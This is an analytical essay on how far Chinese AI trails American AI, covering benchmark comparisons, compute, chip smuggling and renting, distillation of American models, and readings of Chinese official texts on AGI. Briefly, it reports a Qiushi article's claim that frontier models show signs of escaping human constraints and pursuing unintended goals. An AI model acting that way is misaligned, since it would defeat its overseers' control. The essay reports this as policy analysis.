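The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models only on cyber skills. It found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV reported this as a finding about AI in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* then described the result as a gap in "intelligence".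 The cyber gap may not hold for AI in general, since a country could be close behind in hacking and much further behind in scientific research.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models, based on the length of task each could complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla promotes open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. In Mozilla's data, which ran to 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the leader on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. By late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two gaps are not comparable.

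Gaps in per cent are even harder to use. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's earlier figure was lower.

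Stanford's percentage comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the March 2026 scores as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, in which only differences matter, and a 39-point difference means that people can be expected to prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change how often people prefer the American model, but it would shrink the percentage gap between the scores from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent.

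A test can also be too easy to show a gap. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build an online coffee shop, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of them got every function working. The prices differed far more, at $11.91 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. This is good evidence that Chinese models are cheap, but the test cannot show which developer is furthest ahead.

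All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. American companies often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the American lead, based on its author's personal estimate.

Estimates based on released models could instead be too low if China started to hold models back. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, said that by the end of the year China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had raised serious security concerns in Washington. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three futures for such a model, and in one of them it never leaves the laboratories and ministries. The scenario is fictional, but Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign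 access to the country's most advanced models. A secret model would still need chips, so estimates of compute give a rough check on how good it could be.

### How much compute China has

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has 4.6 million now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total covers Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. About 65 per cent of the 2027 figure would come from American-designed chips.

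Estimates of the American lead vary because they compare different things. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the output of two chip companies, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the output of the two countries. Other estimates count the compute each side can use.

| Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered to each country since 2022 | About 7 times | Bogaart and colleagues |
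| Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | About 16 times | ChinaTalk, citing IFP |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's | About 25 times | Somala and Bye |
| Each country's output of AI compute | About 50 times | 80,000 Hours |

80,000 Hours also gives the figure of 16 but applies it to the two countries as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with the United States receiving 72 per cent of the world's new compute and China about 10 per cent, so ChinaTalk's narrower description is more plausible.

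The lead in output is the largest because China gets so much of its compute from American chips. In Abbot Smith's terms, the estimates of output are closer to China's net capability if the United States cut off all supplies, and the others are closer to what China can use today. Counting chips without allowing for their power would also overstate China's share of computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

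#### Chips and memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is short of both good factories and fast memory. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as an H100 and that only 26 per cent of the advanced chips from its manufacturer, SMIC, work. The figure for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is 90 per cent. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

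AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which American rules bar companies from selling to China. 80,000 Hours says that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. This could change, since the Chinese company CXMT has begun making an advanced type, HBM3E, on a small scale.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its new Atlas 950 system, described in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, joins 8,192 chips. Linking chips this way is expensive but workable for training models, though it does much less to lower the cost of running them for users. The US Congress projects that a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, will arrive in 2028.

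#### Smuggled and rented chips

Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, so analysts look for mismatches in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, since customs offices can also classify the same goods differently. The method would also miss any chips that China did not record.

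Renting is a larger source of compute, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's total compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that they provided more than a third of the total. It lowered that estimate after building a new model of Chinese compute, which suggests how uncertain these figures are.

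On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. An assessor now has to guess how well Washington will enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has already delayed releases because it has fewer chips to use.

#### Data-centre power

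Satellites can photograph data centres, as they once photographed missile sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. They put its computing capacity at roughly 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

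The photographs show buildings, but analysts need other evidence to work out how many chips are inside, what type they are and what they are used for. Huawei's documents indicate that its servers there are mainly for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of user.

### Researchers, electricity and data

In December 2026, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, examined six common reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. She argues that observers mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capability, and single examples for the whole picture. For example, a policy paper that calls data a strategic asset is not evidence that Chinese laboratories have better training data.

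China's lag on Epoch's index has been as short as four months, so Qian's claim that the index shows China "nowhere close" to catching up is too strong. The UK institute's cyber figures and Mozilla's estimate also suggest that the gap is small or was narrowing until the autumn. But none of these measurements puts China ahead overall, and the newest suggest that the gap may be widening again.

**Researchers.** Qian plays down the idea that Chinese researchers are going home in large numbers. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

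The figure of 87 describes people who had left China by 2019, so it does not measure how many later graduates stayed. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there. The United States may therefore keep the researchers it has while gaining fewer new ones. Staff numbers are also a crude measure, since DeepSeek built R1 with a small team.

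One of the Chinese researchers quoted in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* worries that they and their peers, though expert at getting the most out of a few chips, lack the risk-taking spirit to define the next approach. If AGI requires a new approach, that lack could matter more than the number of researchers.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China generates less per person, that industry uses almost two thirds of its electricity, and that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Her point about chips is the strongest. The amount per person matters little to a government that wants to power a few very large data centres.

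Heffernan disagrees. He argues that energy will decide the contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. But he estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. This supports Qian for now, because China has far more data-centre power than Huawei chips to use it. Heffernan could still be right by the end of the decade if Chinese chip output grew quickly while American projects waited for power.

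**Data.** Qian disputes the idea that China's size and surveillance system give its developers more data, arguing that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, that apps such as WeChat keep their data closed to outsiders, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Chinese and American laboratories therefore begin training on much the same internet text.

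That early stage of training also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that later training, in which models practise tasks and learn from specialised examples, took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55 per cent by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies such examples is young, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of this material. Interconnected, a technology blog, supports her point by arguing that some Chinese laboratories copy American models mainly to make up quickly for a lack of data.

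Qian judges all three advantages only by whether they would let China overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed they do within the limits of their lead. Power stations and university places could matter little over one year but a good deal over ten.

Spending is easier to measure. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and the largest Chinese ones about $102 billion. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of what state funds provide. A dollar also buys less compute in China. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that sanctions raise the price of compute there by around 60 per cent.

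### How much comes from copying

If American laboratories have 16 times as much compute, a Chinese lag of about six and a half months looks surprisingly short. The usual explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

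Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. But Reuters found independent evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, these show Chinese companies using American models' answers on a large scale, though distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

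IFP has estimated how much China gains from distillation. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. China's observed lag is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead, and 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings. This is why 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

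The result depends heavily on the ratio. If the true ratio were 7, the same rule would predict a lead of about nine months, leaving less than three months to attribute to distillation. IFP also checked its figure for distillation against DeepSeek's experiments, so the figure doesn't rest on subtraction alone, but there are few such experiments. The value of distillation also changes over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that recent versions of Claude have been much better teachers than earlier ones, especially for tasks that need many steps, and that this advantage will fade as other models learn the same skills.

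Chinese developers also gain from American work in ways other than distillation. They can read about methods that work, hire people who know them, or buy last year's training material cheaply. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these benefits.

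tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, accordingly divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. Washington and American companies can shrink the second part. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find ways round. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill, others can freely copy it from that developer. Tom's Hardware puts the possible lag at nine months if the defences hold.

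Copying has a more basic limit for AGI, because nobody can copy a system that does not yet exist. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has stopped its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news outlet's report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave as his reason that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly let a follower overtake. A short lag is therefore good evidence that China could soon match an American AGI, but much weaker evidence that it could build one first or alone.

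### What if China pooled its compute?

China's lag today reflects an industry in which many companies compete for chips and use a lot of them to serve customers. The Chinese government could order these companies to work together. AI Futures Project notes that American chips are also divided among many companies and uses. It starts from a fivefold American lead in compute, yet expects China to be only three to six months behind.

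IFP's rule gives a rough idea of what pooling compute might achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest Chinese developer has a fifth of the compute in Chinese hands that could train leading models. Giving it the rest would multiply its compute by five, a gain of about seven and a half months, which would more than close the present gap. If the project lost the third of the total that ChinaTalk estimates is rented abroad, the gain would fall to between five and six months.

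Even that is probably too generous. The chips come from different makers and sit in different places, so they would not work together as well as a single cluster. Researchers would need time to put them to use, other Chinese companies would have to stop training or serving customers, and the United States could pool its own compute in response. But the example shows why an assessor should not treat the present lag as a limit. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* makes the related point that export controls hamper a whole industry more easily than they prevent a single training run.

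### Why an estimate for AGI is a forecast

The lag in months measures how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. As scaling01 points out, this differs from the time China will need to reach today's American level, which depends on future chips, talent and methods. Any estimate of that time is a forecast, even though the American model to be matched already exists.

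An estimate for AGI also has to assume how much compute AGI requires. To illustrate with invented figures, if training it took the equivalent of 5 million H100s, China's total stock would reach that level in early 2027 on IFP's projection. If it took 50 million, and China's compute kept nearly doubling every year, the date would be some time in 2030. This tenfold difference in the assumed requirement moves the date by about three and a half years, whereas analysts' estimates of the model gap differ only by months. Better methods could bring the date forward, but no number of chips would be enough if present methods cannot produce AGI.

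The same lag in time may also become a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If the leading score rises 14 index points a year, a developer six months behind is 7 points behind. If AI began to do much of the research and the score rose twice as fast, six months would be 14 points. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. This is also a forecast, and Anthropic would benefit from the policy.

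### What the capacity is for

AI chips are general-purpose, so even an exact count of China's chips would not show what they were for. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, says that leading American laboratories are betting on superior hardware to produce transformative capabilities, while China follows a different strategy, partly because of export controls. Chip counts cannot show how much of this difference comes from choice and how much from a lack of chips, which is a question about intention.

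These measurements can even make a choice look like an inability. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the country's own chip industry. China ended up with fewer good chips than it could have had. A government that did not care about AGI might do that, but so might one that wanted AGI badly enough to spend years making itself independent of American suppliers.

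## What Chinese official texts say about AGI

China's chip purchases don't clearly show whether its government wants AGI, so official texts are the obvious place to look. Chinese leaders publish many, including plans, speeches and readouts (short official summaries of closed meetings). Readers disagree about what the texts reveal, partly because the Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

### One term, two translations

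*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) combines *tongyong*, "general" or "for general use", with the ordinary Chinese words for artificial intelligence. Translators render it as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". The second term means any model that can handle many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already could in 2022. If a Chinese ministry promises to develop it, readers will infer an ambition to match the human mind if the term is translated as "AGI", but an interest in better chatbots if it is translated as "general-purpose AI".

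*Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates the same Chinese term in two ways in one sentence. It describes a project with a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" as a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI". The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced the project in May 2021. Its immediate aim was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce, and general-purpose AI would be enough for that.

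Chinese writers can use clearer terms when they want to. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, of a transition from "weak AI" to "strong AI", as ChinaTalk reports. In January 2026 the same newspaper published a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. The dialogue contrasted people's enthusiasm about *tongyong rengong zhineng* with how they talk about superintelligence (*chaoji rengong zhineng*). Given that contrast, the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng* almost certainly means AGI here.

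Chinese readers of American documents have faced a similar problem since September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. A Chinese analyst who took it literally could mistake any federal office's use of a chatbot for work on superintelligence.

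### From the 2017 plan to the 2023 readout

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The plan also uses the ambiguous term "general artificial intelligence". Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes its reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". This reference committed the state to a line of research, which is a much weaker commitment than one to build AGI.

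Xi held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in October 2018. He called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the field. He wanted breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI.

Local governments and institutes used the term "general artificial intelligence" before the Politburo did. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to do basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so in this case "AGI" is the right translation.

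The Politburo first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) in public in April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. In one sentence of the readout of a meeting on the economy, it called for attention to developing the technology, building an innovation ecosystem for it and guarding against its risks. This made the subject a priority for the leadership, but the sentence set no target and did not define the term.

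Chinese officials and scholars often explain such sentences afterwards in state media. According to ChinaTalk, a People's Daily opinion article cited the meeting a couple of months later and explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do several kinds of task. It added that general-purpose AI was still in its "early stages". That fits chatbots, which already existed, better than human-level AI. But an opinion article has less authority than the Politburo, and its author may also have been guessing what the term meant.

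The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then listed the term as a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The projects it described were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, far too few to train a frontier model.

Beijing's city government issued measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, in May 2023, within a month of the Politburo meeting. The city promised shared computing power, open training data and money for research on large models. It also promised to explore "new paths" towards AGI, including embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other body) and systems modelled on the brain. But most of the measures must concern general-purpose AI, because the city wanted to apply the technology in government, medicine, finance and self-driving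 cars under a plan that ran only to 2025.

Other places followed. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and co-hosted a national competition whose winners could receive large subsidies for projects they brought to the province. Inner Mongolia also held a competition. In April 2025 Shanghai's government named embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of AGI. These measures committed local officials to spend money on work labelled AGI, and gave teams working on large models a good reason to use the label in their funding applications.

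### Texts from 2025 and 2026

Xi held a second Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after the release of DeepSeek-R1. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, and hardware and software that China could control. His aim, in Johnson's translation, was to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi also asked for an emphasis on applications.

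None of the phrases Johnson quotes from the session contains the term for AGI, but the Politburo may have heard about the idea that day. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the session, believes AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The choice of Zheng shows that someone with this idea had access to the leadership, but not that the leaders agreed with him.

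In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a policy of using AI throughout the economy and government. They set targets of 70 per cent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. These are the firmest numbers in any of the texts. They measure how widely AI is used, so whether China meets them need not depend on building better models or leading the world in research.

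That autumn the Party's Central Committee made recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) lists the future industries the Committee named as new drivers of growth, and AGI is not among them. They are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G.

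The Chinese term for AGI appears in the full plan of March 2026. In Qian's translation, the government undertakes to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, it promotes general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) and models for particular industries. Qian argues that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but not now that the plan treats AGI and general-purpose models separately. This is persuasive, because Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so the government would not need to explore pathways toward them.

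DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, calls the five-year plan a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030. But "explore" is a cautious verb, and Qian points out that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is coming soon and will change everything.

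Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 went further in describing powerful AI, but mainly as something to control. ECNS's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines. The Chinese wording, which Guangming Daily quotes, is "when machines begin to think". Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, explained "fast" mainly as home-grown technology, industrial support and applications. The definite commitments it listed were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning scheme for 30 countries.

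On 16 November *Qiushi* published an article on global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst". The technical meaning, AI that rapidly improves itself, fits better because the article also described advanced AI agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution.

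Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It was one sentence in an essay that also covered deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons, unequal access to AI and foreign export controls. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that it did not call for slowing down. The *Qiushi* editor who accepted the essay presumably thought the idea respectable, but the essay did not commit the state either to building AGI or to refraining from it.

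Some later texts took a different tone. Ten days afterwards, People's Daily Online's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presented AI as a new engine of growth, with robot arms, smart vehicles and driverless mining trucks. In People's Daily on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, head of a provincial academy of social sciences, quoted Xi on human control and listed loss of control among risks such as deepfakes and misuse of data. The same month Gao Wen, now a member of a national AI advisory committee, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development came first. According to a Russian report of his remarks, he opposed restrictions based on fear of AI, except for systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

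### Two readings of the same passages

Johnson concludes that AGI is a top-priority Party project and has moved from an implicit objective to an explicit policy goal. He argues that frontier research and diffusion support each other in this strategy, so an emphasis on applications does not show indifference to AGI.

In early 2025 ChinaTalk published an essay in the form of a debate between a Believer, who thinks that China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who does not. The debate covered what China wants, not whether it could succeed. ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, because it saw no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon and no centralised national project. The table's sceptical reading of the April 2025 session, which took place after the essay was published, applies the same argument.

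| Passage | Johnson's reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan: theory of general AI | General intelligence was a core research target from the start | A general interest in AI, with facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation as the real priorities |
| 2018 session: "uncharted zones" | A blueprint that presupposed AGI | Praise for AI of every kind |
| April 2023 readout: the term itself | Not discussed | Probably large language models, after ChatGPT |
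| Beijing's measures, May 2023 | The first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable | Mostly applications, such as health care and city management |
| April 2025 session: "win the advantage" | A tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable | A call for self-reliance and useful products |
| AI+ | A national benchmark for "applied AGI" | AI in everything, with AGI left out |

The sceptical reading is better for most of these passages. Johnson's case depends on the phrase "new-generation AI". He takes Xi's later use of the phrase to cover AGI because the State Council's 2017 definition included general AI. By that method, almost any Chinese statement about AI since 2017 would count as evidence of interest in AGI, including statements that a state with no such interest would make. American analysts made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons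 programme, although the tubes were also suitable for conventional rockets.

Johnson makes a similar leap with large models. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries, and he took this to mean that AGI had become part of industrial strategy. The March 2026 plan separates general large models from AGI, which makes his interpretation look wrong. He is also inconsistent about the earliest texts. He quotes the Chinese term from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using it. He also leaves out the Politburo's April 2023 readout, which would have been some of his best evidence.

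But the Skeptic sets a high bar for being "AGI-pilled", which ChinaTalk defines as believing that AI will likely surpass people in nearly every relevant field within years, not decades. A government could want AGI, pay for research on it and expect it in 2045 without meeting that definition. The Skeptic also treats each mention of hospitals or traffic as evidence against an interest in AGI. Johnson is right that a state can pursue both AGI and such applications, and the Five-Year Plan has since supported his view by putting AGI research next to the deployment of models.

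The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a goal can be explicit without being urgent. In an invented example, an analyst starts 2026 with three possibilities: that the state is sprinting for AGI (0.1), that it has a long-term interest in AGI (0.4), or that it cares only about applications (0.5). She puts the probability that the plan would include its sentence on AGI at 0.5 if the state is sprinting, because it might then prefer to say nothing, 0.8 if it has a long-term interest, and 0.1 if it cares only about applications. By Bayes' rule, her estimates for the three possibilities become 0.12, 0.76 and 0.12. The sentence is strong evidence against the state caring only about applications, but it barely changes the probability of a sprint.

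ChinaTalk said that radical centralisation of resources, together with a change in the tone of public statements, could change its verdict. The tone has changed somewhat, though whether money and chips have followed is a separate question. In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He also warned provinces against reckless spending, which sounds more like a government trying to manage a boom than one starting a crash programme.

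Chinese commentators also disagree with Johnson. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes a pragmatic path that favours specialised systems with tangible returns over speculative breakthroughs towards AGI. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party theory journal, that people do not really want AI to be a separate "mind". He called it a new tool of production that extends human abilities. Yet he wanted China to stop following foreign breakthroughs and start leading, and he admitted that the country still depends on others for advanced training chips. Marxist language about tools is therefore not proof of modest technical aims.

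### CSET's survey of research

One way to avoid the translation problem is to look at what researchers do. CSET used public information to find out who in China was working towards general AI and what steps they were taking. It rejected the term "AGI" because it is ambiguous and people associate it with human-level intelligence. Instead, it looked for work towards broadly capable AI that can operate on its own in new circumstances.

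For the survey, CSET first asked which routes to such AI were possible in principle, then looked for Chinese work on each. It identified three areas: machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain–computer interfaces. CSET collected data on the people, institutions and research involved, and built a database and a prototype "watchboard". Analysts could use the watchboard to follow events and perhaps forecast them, and other researchers could add to the data.

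An analyst using this approach could notice a programme that never used the words *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The analyst would also notice a shift towards methods that American laboratories neglect, for example in a brain-inspired project at a provincial institute. An analyst who counted only large language models would miss both.

Because the definition is broad, the survey may include a team working on brain–computer interfaces to help paralysed patients, or an image-recognition system that has nothing to do with general intelligence. The survey is therefore better evidence of what China could draw on than of what its government has decided. CSET relied on what Chinese researchers were willing to publish, so it would miss most secret work. But analysts who ran a watchboard for years might notice if leading researchers suddenly stopped publishing, as Georgy Flerov noticed with American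 physicists in 1942.

### What official texts can show

Official texts are a fair guide to priorities if the reader looks at how much space and precision each subject gets. The State Council set percentage targets for the spread of AI at two dates, whereas the Five-Year Plan has only one cautious verb about AGI. Because Chinese officials work towards written targets, this suggests that a provincial governor will hear more complaints about slow adoption than about slow progress towards AGI.

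Chinese official texts also show which ideas have become acceptable. In 2018 Xi described the frontier of AI without naming AGI. By 2026 the national plan named it and *Qiushi* discussed threats to human survival. A change in vocabulary can precede a change in policy, but it may only mean that officials have been reading foreign news about AGI.

Some of the vocabulary in official texts originates below the top leadership. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectuals help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, and that not all of it comes from Xi's pronouncements. Qian finds signs of this in the Five-Year Plan, whose pairing of general and industry-specific models closely matches an idea that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, put forward in 2024. A phrase in a plan may therefore reflect a scientist's successful lobbying more than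 a leader's considered intention.

Qian describes state-backed laboratories that interpret AI+ creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a "self-evolving closed loop", in which an AI system was trained further on data from its own use of tools. The institute claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American researchers would probably call this a step towards AI that improves itself. The institute instead presented it in terms of agents and the state's AI+ targets, so an analyst searching for the Chinese equivalent of "recursive self-improvement" would not have found the paper.

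Qian concludes that it is wrong to judge China's determination by how often AGI appears in policy documents or corporate speeches. She advises tracking capabilities instead. This helps show what Chinese laboratories can do, but it is difficult to infer from their capabilities whether China has decided to pursue AGI.

Official texts are a poor guide to secret decisions, because a government that had ordered a crash programme would probably not announce it. Leaders' speeches can also be published long after they are given. On 1 December 2026 *Qiushi* published a speech about the internet that Xi had given to the Politburo on 28 November 2025, as the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported. If Xi spoke to the Politburo about AGI this autumn, the speech might not be published until late 2027, and the full text might never be released.

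The texts also do not establish what resources the state has committed to AGI. Analysts have to assess that from budgets and chip allocations, because a ministry can feature AGI prominently in a document and provide only 1,024 processors, or approve the purchase of a million without mentioning AGI.

### Writing for foreigners

Much of China's public language about AI also reaches foreign audiences. Xi gave his July speech at an international conference, where he presented Chinese open-source AI as a global public good and offered training to developing countries. Meta.mk's report describes this as an attempt to make Beijing an alternative to Washington in AI governance. A promise to dominate AGI would have undermined that aim, whatever Xi intended.

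Reassuring statements are open to the same doubt. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer replies that Ding was being diplomatic and did not want to alarm Americans. A state would want to say this whether or not it was racing, so Ding's remark should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether China is.

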